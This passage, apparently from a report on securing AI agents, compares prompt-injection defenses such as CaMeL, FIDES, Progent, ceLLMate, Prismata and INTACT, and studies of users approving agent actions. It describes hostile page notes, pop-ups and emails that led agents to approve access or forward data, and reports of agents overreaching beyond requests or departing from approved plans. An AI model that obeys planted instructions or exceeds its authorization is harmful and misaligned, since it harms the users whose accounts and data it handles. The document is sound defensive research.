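The written instruction told the model that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorize an approval. The check enforces the same policy, but the model had to apply it while reading the attacker's note. With the instruction in place, one of ten approvals that the user had requested failed to go through. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the attack's success rate, with a 95% interval from 35% to 93%.

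The same instruction worked much better on another version of the pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. Those pages labeled the parties by role and used the usual wording of consent screens, which may have helped the model recognize the situation. A developer who tested only on such pages would have trusted the instruction too much.

With the check in place, the note still misled the agents in all 70 runs. They sent 103 requests, because some tried again after a refusal, and the service rejected all of them. This zero is stronger evidence than the zero Anthropic reported for auto mode in the browser, which might not hold against a more skilled attacker. A more persuasive note would have made no difference in Hossen's setup, because the code compared each request with a set fixed before the agent opened any page.

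Hossen included runs in which the user had named the action, because a service that refused everything would also have stopped every attack. All 73 runs completed with the check on. In another control, the user named one account and the page requested access to a different one with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the page's account in all five runs, and the service refused each time. It would have allowed the approvals if the envelope had listed only the client. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight runs and did not submit anything.

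Despite the check, attacks could still reach the user by one route, the agent's final answer. In 49 of 53 blocked attacks on the consent screen, that answer listed approving the access as a next step. A user who followed that advice would press the button personally, so the click would be genuine. Hossen therefore recommends that the product report the service's decision directly rather than rely on the agent's summary.

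The 73 successful attacks do not establish a general success rate, because each scenario used one direct, visible note. In side tests, a less direct note misled Haiku in 4 of 10 runs and an older OpenAI model in none of 10. The more important limitation is that the defense was tested only with correct envelopes, which the server received at the start of every run. Hossen wrote the envelope by hand in some runs, and in the others a small program derived it from the user's words. That program recognized only the two forms of request used in the controls and treated every other request as authorizing nothing. The 73 completed controls therefore show that the comparison works when the envelope is right, but not how often a real product would misread an ordinary request.

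The check also took the scope from the application's own pending request, so an application that asked for too much could pass. Hossen says a deployed envelope would have to name the scope as well. The check protects only the actions that pass through it. Atlas's blocked purchase button had the same weakness, because Amazon's shopping assistant could place the order instead.

### CaMeL

Hossen's check applies at the last step of a task. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes the plan at the start, before the system reads any untrusted data. It follows a two-model pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), this pattern keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

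The planning model sees the user's request and decides on the steps. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and returns its results in containers that the planner can pass along without reading what is inside. Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planner can choose the steps and the recipient from the request alone. A hostile email may spoil the summary, but it cannot add a recipient or a step.

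This separation makes the agent less flexible. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), which presents a competing design, notes that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal architecture and affects how well the agent completes tasks. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) argues that CaMeL struggles with web tasks, where the next step often depends on what the last page contained.

### FIDES

FIDES, a design from Microsoft, lets the planner react to some of what the agent finds, while code tracks where each piece of data came from. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every item two labels. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines items, the result is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read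 the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, the readers of a text based on both are

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

Before the agent takes a consequential action, code checks that the decision did not depend on untrusted data. It also checks that every recipient is allowed to read the information before the agent sends it out. This second check does not prevent an injection by itself, but it limits the damage, because a misled agent still cannot send a private document to a stranger.

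With labels alone, an assistant would be nearly useless for email, because every decision after the planner had read one stranger's message would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data in variables, named containers like those in CaMeL, and the planner works with the names. If the planner's next step depends on the contents, a model without tools can read them and answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. For example, that model can check whether any of three emails contains a meeting request. If the answer is yes, the planner can have the details extracted and sent to the calendar without seeing them. An attacker could still cause an unwanted calendar entry, but a yes or no cannot carry new instructions to the planner.

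Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals across simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES stopped all of them when its policy checks were on, but let 21 through when it hid data without checking actions.

The cost was high. The table gives the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack:

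| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same checks. That is the right comparison for a bank that has already decided to enforce the rules. A customer still deciding whether to enforce them would compare FIDES with the unprotected agent. By that comparison, the completion rate in banking fell by almost half.

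Some of this loss came from the model. GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, completion in the travel setting rose from 41% to 68%. Other tasks failed because the rules worked as intended, which a better model can't change. In banking, 43.8% of the tasks depended on data the agent had to read first, such as a file with instructions for a payment. The tested version left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, which might have allowed some of these tasks to succeed.

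The perfect security result also depends on the labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company would have to choose its labels without knowing where the next attack will appear. If a hostile message appeared in a field marked as trusted, the code would accept it as a valid reason to act. The rules also don't cover false answers, so a hostile email could still make the agent give the user an empty or misleading summary.

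### Progent and AC4A

Progent places a check between the agent and its tools without changing the agent's internal design. Its policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. One rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice, and another might let the agent read only the 20 most recent emails. Code then blocks any call that matches no rule.

Writing such rules by hand for every task would be tedious, so a language model drafts them from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. The model can revise the rules as the task proceeds, but a planted instruction might cause the model to loosen them. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with a solver, a program that can determine whether one set of logical conditions falls within another. A new policy takes effect automatically only if every call it allows was already allowed by the old one. Any expansion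 needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. One item on the list is to send a summary of recent mail over Slack, so the agent needs more tools, and the approver has to agree to expand the rules. When the agent then learns the user's Slack name, the system narrows the rule to that recipient without asking for approval. If another email contains instructions to forward the inbox to an outsider, sending email would require a further expansion, which the approver can refuse.

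On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of test cases without Progent and in 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many user tasks as before, so the trade-off looks much better than FIDES's. However, the main tests automatically accepted every expansion of permissions, to represent a careless user. The guarantee that permissions never grow without approval therefore gave little protection in those tests, and the 1.0% depended on how well the language model wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero.

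Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer's workload was small, but the reviewer would still have to tell necessary expansions from hostile ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, which people easily get wrong. It also warns that hostile content in a tool's results may relax the rules during an update. The solver protects against this only if the approver refuses the hostile expansion.

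*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives the user more direct control. It defines a permission as a resource and an action, such as reading the calendar for January 2026. The resources form a hierarchy, so permission for a year covers its months. The framework subtracts the permissions the user has granted from those an action needs, and allows the action only if none remain. An agent with permission to read a calendar and create events could not delete an old meeting to make room for a new one, whether a stranger's instructions or a misunderstanding led it to try.

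The same permissions work for connectors and for parts of web pages. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A with a game and with a flight booking that involves a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. These case studies show that the permissions can work on real services, but they don't measure how many attacks AC4A would stop or how many ordinary tasks it would block.

### ceLLMate and the meaning of a click

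Rules about tools work well when a tool's name describes its effect, as "send email" does. A browser agent mostly clicks and types, and a click may open a message or delete it. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that an agent blocked from opening a website directly could still reach it through a search engine.

The ceLLMate design checks the requests that the browser sends to a website instead of the clicks that produce them. A request to place an order is the same whichever button the agent pressed. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap" that describes what each type of request does, and they or another trusted party writes policies, such as allowing a purchase below a certain amount. A language model chooses the policies that fit the user's task, without access to any web page. The user confirms the choice, and code in a browser extension enforces the policies.

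Writing good rules takes care even at this level. An agent allowed to check out a cart worth less than $50 could check out two carts worth $49 each, so ceLLMate can also count requests and allow only one purchase.

Meng and colleagues report that ceLLMate blocked attacks from WASP, a benchmark for web agents, while adding 7.25% to 15% to response times. Leading models chose and filled in policies with more than 94% accuracy, so some tasks get the wrong permissions unless the user corrects them on the confirmation screen. ceLLMate also rejects requests that don't name a website, such as "purchase a coffee maker". The user would need to name the site, as in "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon".

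### Prismata and trust within a page

Prismata requires no cooperation from the website. A web page is structured as a tree, in which a section might contain a list, the list an item and the item a button. For each button or field, a model receives only the user's task and the path from the top of the page to that element, and decides whether the task needs the element. Hostile text in a product review therefore cannot influence the decision about a button in the account settings.

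Sometimes the path itself contains a stranger's text, so Prismata also reads each path from the top, one level at a time, and looks for signs that outside content is about to begin, such as a heading for customer reviews. Everything below such a sign gets a lower level of trust, and no later decision can raise that level. The agent's final permission for an element is the stricter of the two results. Code then removes or disables whatever the agent may not use.

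Chrome already limits its agent to relevant sites, but Prismata can also separate a shop's reviews from its checkout when both have the same origin. Prismata depends on pages having a recognizable structure. Villa and Tan examined 90,408 pieces of outside content on 5,664 pages and found that only 1.2% lay on the path to something an agent could use. In 94 of these cases, no warning sign came first. That is about 0.1% of all the outside content, but 8.7% of the content on such a path. Language models helped label the pages, so the counts may contain errors.

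In tests on realistic copies of shopping, forum and programming sites, three kinds of hostile pop-up misled an unprotected agent in 85.5% of cases on average. Prismata reduced this to 0.7%. Without an attack, the agent completed 29.9% of its tasks without Prismata and 26.6% with it, about one-ninth fewer. Under attack, Prismata raised completion from 4.5% to 23.0%, since an agent that ignores a pop-up can continue its task.

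These results are strong for pop-ups but provide less evidence about planted reviews, the example that motivates the design. WASP tests attacks of that sort, but only one attack in 21 succeeded even without Prismata, which left little room for improvement. Villa and Tan also exclude attacks that stay within the task, such as fake reviews that steer a shopper towards a product.

### INTACT and the source of page content

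*What It Is, Not What It Says* criticizes Prismata for leaving a model to infer who wrote each part of a page. The paper's own design, INTACT, records which program created or changed each element as the page loads. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's ordinary records attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site because outside scripts had written them into the page. A defense that relies on those records would trust these third-party elements.

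INTACT then shows the planning model one element at a time. The model can act only on that element, so a planted note cannot make it click a button elsewhere. Code rejects actions that the element doesn't support, and prompts the user before the agent acts on anything from a third party.

To test this, the researchers told the model to obey planted instructions, so the results don't show how often a normal agent would be fooled. An ordinary planner followed the attack on 73.1% of 1,091 pages. With INTACT, 12.8% of attacks produced a proposed step, and each such step could reach the user only as a request for consent. Ordinary tasks would rarely have caused such requests, since 979 of the 1,091 needed no action on third-party content.

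The study reports that isolating the elements disrupted 3.7% of tasks. A language model judged 10.0% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, compared with 4.9% of the ordinary planner's. These figures concern plans rather than completed tasks. Planning with INTACT also took 83 seconds per task instead of 2.5, which would annoy most users, but according to the study, running more of the calls in parallel should remove most of the delay.

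### Who has to act

The designs need cooperation from different parties:

| Design | Product maker | User or employer | Website or connected service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority envelope | Sends the task's limits with the agent's requests | Names the client and account, or the webhook address | Recognizes the agent and checks the limits |
| CaMeL | Separates planning from reading | States the task | Nothing new |
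| FIDES | Tracks labels and enforces policies | Decides which data to trust and who may read it | Nothing new, if the product can label its data |
| Progent | Adds the check and drafts the rules | Approves expansions | Nothing new |
| AC4A | Intercepts the agent's actions | Grants permissions | Maps its pages and functions to resources |
| ceLLMate | Enforces policies in the browser | Confirms them | Publishes a sitemap |
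| Prismata | Labels and filters each page | States the task | Nothing new |
| INTACT | Traces content and isolates elements | Consents to actions on third-party content | Nothing new |

A product maker could adopt Prismata or INTACT without the cooperation of other services, which makes them more practical for the open web. The authority envelope gives a firmer result, but each service has to know that an agent is making the request and has to receive the user's limits through a channel that web pages can't alter. Perplexity's refusal to identify Comet's assistant to Amazon shows how the first of these requirements could go unmet.

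Meng and colleagues expect websites to cooperate because sites want to protect their customers and developers already publish similar security information. The INTACT study is more pessimistic, noting that sites have been slow to adopt even established protections. Its view seems more realistic for small sites. A large shop has more reason to take part, although one that dislikes agents might use a sitemap to refuse them altogether. Employers or other trusted parties could also write ceLLMate's policies, so a site's developers wouldn't have to do all the work.

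Companies can move sooner with their own applications because they control both the agent and the service. For example, an employer's expense site could refuse to change an employee's bank account unless the employee's request named that change. This would stop the altered reimbursement in the earlier example of a hotel bill with hidden text, even if the text misled both the assistant and its AI reviewer. Hossen notes that the check for a webhook could also run in the user's browser, since the request contains the whole address. A consent screen is harder to check there because only the service has the full record of what the application has requested.

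### The objection from open-ended tasks

People often use an assistant because they don't know the steps in advance. Someone who asks it to deal with whatever is in the inbox cannot list every recipient, file and website beforehand. Critics of fixed rules argue that limits tight enough to stop an attacker will also stop much of this work. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, cited by Hossen, argue similarly that an attacker can construct a situation in which a forbidden data transfer looks legitimate, and that rules strict enough to block it also block legitimate transfers.

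The designers have several replies. Hossen would ask the user to restate the task with the missing detail, such as the webhook's address. Progent lets the rules expand during the task, with approval. Meng and colleagues accept that ceLLMate will refuse vague requests, and add that a human security expert might not know what to permit either. FIDES can pass the planner a small, restricted fact from an untrusted source. Prismata reassesses what the task requires on each new page.

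These replies work best when little information is missing or the user can easily supply it. They work less well when the user wants the assistant to follow instructions in the document, as in the banking tasks that FIDES blocked. Code that has only the file's untrusted label to go on cannot distinguish a genuine payment instruction from a forged one. The system can trust the file, refuse the payment or ask the user.

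Refusing is reasonable for payments, new access to an account and other actions that are hard to undo, because restating a request is far less trouble for the user than a stolen account. For sorting mail or drafting a reply, the same strictness would cause more trouble than it prevents. Asking the user allows more tasks to be completed, but protection then depends on the user noticing a wrong account number or an unnecessary permission.

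## Studies of users who approve actions or set limits

User approval protects people only if they read the requests and recognize the bad ones. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe approval fatigue at Cursor, which makes a coding agent: after enough repeated prompts, people stop reading carefully. Vendors ask users to choose permissions and watch for suspicious actions, so a division of responsibility that relies on users has to allow for fatigue.

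### Older evidence from phones and privacy notices

Researchers knew about this problem long before AI assistants. Early smartphone apps asked for all their permissions at installation. Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites a 2012 Android study by Felt and colleagues as evidence that people may overlook or misunderstand such permissions. It also cites McDonald and Cranor's 2008 work on privacy policies, which showed how burdensome reading becomes when every service has its own notice.

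Phones later moved mostly to asking for permission when an app needs something, such as the user's location. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this suits phones because an app needs only a few resources. An assistant may need many pieces of data for a single request. The phone studies therefore give good reason to expect fatigue, but they can't show how often people miss a harmful request from an assistant.

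### Approval rates in Claude Code

The largest published figures on approval come from Claude Code, whose users mostly write software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. If 97% of them deserve approval, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, but a programmer may reject a plan simply because another design would be better, so this figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

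Users' settings are stronger evidence that many don't want to review each step. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals turned off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script names the script but doesn't describe what its code will do, so reading the request more carefully would not help. Like the disclosed attacks, these reports don't give a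 failure rate.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

In a coding study, Anthropic measured whether people notice dangerous permission requests. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

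The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. The AI reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that the reviewer had allowed.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, not the same person before and after tiring. Those who reached 50 requests may have worked faster from the start. The early figure matters more for product design, because if people miss five in six dangerous commands before fatigue has had much time to build, showing them fewer requests will not be enough.

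These testers also had little reason to be careful, since the code wasn't theirs and mistakes had no consequences for them. A programmer with access to a live customer database might do better. Anthropic published the result to support a new default setting, so it had an interest in the outcome. A request to email a named person is much easier to understand than a command, so 13.6% is not an estimate for office assistants. Despite these limitations, the gap between the testers and the AI reviewer is too large to dismiss.

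### Interruptions and check-ins

Users who stop approving each step can still watch the assistant and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, found that experienced users of Claude Code used full automatic approval more than new users did, and also interrupted more. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, full automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to more than 40% among the most experienced, while the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%. Claude Code required approval for each action by default at the time, so part of the increase in automatic approval may come from people learning where the setting was.

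The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users had not simply stopped supervising. But among the longest-running sessions, the time Claude worked before stopping grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes in three months, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude's check-ins roughly double while user interruptions rise only slightly, so much of the additional oversight comes from the assistant itself. Check-ins are useful when a request is ambiguous, because Claude can detect that information is missing. They are much less useful against prompt injection, because an assistant that has accepted a planted instruction may not detect a reason to check in.

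### Rules that users write in advance

Standing rules seem useful because people can set them calmly before the requests begin. Yan tested this in August 2026 with US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each received $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. After exclusions, 113 participants remained.

All of them supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and trip planning, with no attacker involved. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. The overreach included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

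One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an AI reviewer that allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Measure | Approval of every action | AI reviewer | Users' own rules |
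|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average decision time, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group with its own rules was the least protected against overreach. After statistical adjustment, its rate of blocked overreach was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than in the group with the AI reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through. The rules reduced the number of requests but did not reliably save time when setup time was included.

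Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was about to act, and they then usually approved. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

The higher approval rate may partly reflect who received the requests, since people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see any requests in it, but this can't explain the whole result. Ten of the 35 rule writers had chosen "never" for reading private messages, which blocked it automatically, yet the action still went ahead for 19 of the 35 (54%), compared with 12 of the 34 people (35%) who were asked to approve every action. Yan's data don't show why, but people who had written rules may have felt that they had already been careful.

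Participants also approved actions similar to ones they had said, before the task, that they would never allow. When the assistant asked to do something that went beyond the user's request and matched a "never" answer, the rule writers approved it in 24 of 56 cases. The wording may have contributed, because the earlier questions stated that the user had not asked for the action, whereas the later requests only described it, as in "Read your private messages". Users might answer differently if the approval screen said "You didn't ask for this", but the product would first need a way to determine whether that was true.

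Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a product's satisfaction scores would not have revealed the weaker protection.

The study was limited because nobody's money or messages were at risk, and one short session can't show how people would revise their rules over months. The categories were also broad, so a "never" on spending would have blocked the airport ride the task required. Yet only ten of 35 participants chose "never" for private information, which would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended. Among those assigned at random, the gap between writing rules and approving every action was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of them had written rules.

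The result for the AI reviewer is weak evidence about reviewers that block actions themselves. Yan's reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. If it had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all seven, along with three necessary actions.

A real product would also need to decide which rule applies to each tool. Yan did this by hand for the experiment and separately tested a language model on the same task. Under a simulated "never" rule, the model missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

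### Simulated users in Janus

Permission designs are hard to compare because users may tire, guess or change their minds. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) address this with a system that can run different designs on the same tasks. They built six permission assistants that involve the user to different degrees, and tested them in three scenarios with three programs that stand in for the user, called synthetic responders.

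Their example of a hard case is an email asking for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and often only the user knows which. The best argument for keeping people involved is that neither a general rule nor a model can supply that knowledge.

Brigham and colleagues found that user input can significantly strengthen privacy and security, and that AI help can reduce the mental effort of making decisions. No design performed best in every context. One of the assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule. Yan reports that the tests showed a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one.

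Synthetic responders make the comparison fair because every design is tested against the same behavior. But the researchers decide how the responders behave, including how fatigue affects them. Janus can therefore show what would happen if people tired in a certain way. Only studies of real people can show whether they do, or measure mental effort, which a program doesn't experience.

### Predicting what users would share

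Another way to reduce permission requests is to predict users' answers. Wu and colleagues asked 205 US participants to train an imaginary personal assistant. For 20 tasks, participants chose whether the assistant should share particular data with a tool always, once, not this time or never. Five tasks included data that the tool did not need, and participants saw a warning that this could happen.

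Oversharing was common. Only 3.0% of participants never shared unnecessary data, and none made the right choice for every item. When participants wrongly believed that unnecessary data was needed, they shared it about 78% of the time. When they recognized that it was unnecessary, they refused 62.5% of the time, so understanding the task reduced oversharing considerably but did not eliminate it. They were more careful with sensitive data, such as Social Security numbers, and sometimes withheld it even when the task required it.

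The researchers then built a model to predict these choices. It combines a language model, which uses a person's earlier decisions, with a method that finds other people who made similar decisions. It predicted 85.1% of choices correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when only high-confidence predictions were used, but these covered 25.9% of the requests and left the rest to the user.

The test used only the "always" and "never" answers. Of these 7,563 answers, 5,244 were "always", so a program that shared everything would have been right 69.3% of the time. Without any record of a person's earlier choices, the model was right 66.9% of the time, which is slightly worse. Adding the person's decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%. The complete model is clearly better than sharing everything, but it would still have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had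 chosen "never".

Accuracy was also lowest where a mistake would matter most, at 59.1% for payment details and 63.6% for employment details. Most of the errors with payment details were refusals to share data the person would have shared, which is safer than oversharing but means interrupting the user again.

A model that accurately predicts a user's decisions also copies the bad ones. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) found a trade-off between matching users' decisions and safety in Android-style permissions. Language models' decisions matched those of the majority of users in up to 86% of cases. Giving a model someone's own privacy preferences brought its decisions closer to that person's, but following those preferences strictly could be less safe, because people tend to grant too much access. According to Help Net Security's *AI vs. you*, the study collected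 more than 14,000 decisions from over 300 participants.

Both studies recorded answers about hypothetical sharing. Yan's participants often went back on such answers within minutes, while still in a simulation. A product that learned from real approvals would not rely on hypothetical answers, but it would also learn from tired users and could record a habit of clicking "allow" as a permanent preference.

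### Alternatives to approval at every step

Each alternative saves the user some work by taking away some control:

| Approach | What the user gains | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | One decision about the whole task | Control over steps the plan left open |
| Asking only about irreversible actions | Fewer requests, with more at stake in each | A say over reading and over edits that seem reversible |
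| Standing rules | Firm limits, if the rules say "allow" or "never" | Judgment about individual cases |
| Predicted preferences | Few requests about familiar data | The decision, and the chance to choose better than last time |
| An AI reviewer | Long periods of uninterrupted work | The decision, and sometimes the knowledge that there was one |

Anthropic introduced plan approval in Claude Code because people stop paying attention to repeated approval requests, and it finds that users most want to judge the overall strategy. A plan also shows them how the steps fit together. But users approve the plan before the assistant has read everything, and the assistant may then depart from it. In one case, Claude visited a website that an approved plan hadn't mentioned. Plan approval is a much stronger safeguard when ordinary code enforces the plan.

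Asking users to approve only irreversible actions focuses their attention where a mistake does the most harm, but it is hard to decide which actions are irreversible. Reading private messages can do irreversible harm even though it changes nothing in the account, because nobody can take back a message once an attacker has it. Whether an edit can be undone depends on the setting. Claude Code's auto mode allows changes inside a project folder without review, partly because programmers keep a history of their files and can inspect the changes later, but an office worker's folder may have no such history.

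Approvals can also carry over to similar actions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents ConLeash, which reuses an approval only for the same tool and within set limits on what that tool may do. This is safer than "always allow", though only 16 people rated it in the user study.

An AI reviewer takes over the most work, and Anthropic's did not get worse as sessions grew longer, unlike the human testers. Data from real use gives some support to the test result. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled test, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

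Anthropic found in an earlier test that the reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what employees had authorized, while blocking only 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Claude's chat assistant did something similar in the unannounced decision, when it treated a request as approval for a draft. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

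The evidence suggests that few people do. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This extends a design tested mainly on programmers to people who work with mail and documents. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That may be a reasonable use of human attention, since a person who sees one serious request a day is unlikely to develop a habit of clicking. But Yan's participants faced 10 to 18 requests in a few minutes, and many of Anthropic's testers faced far more, so neither study shows how well people judge a request when it is the only one.
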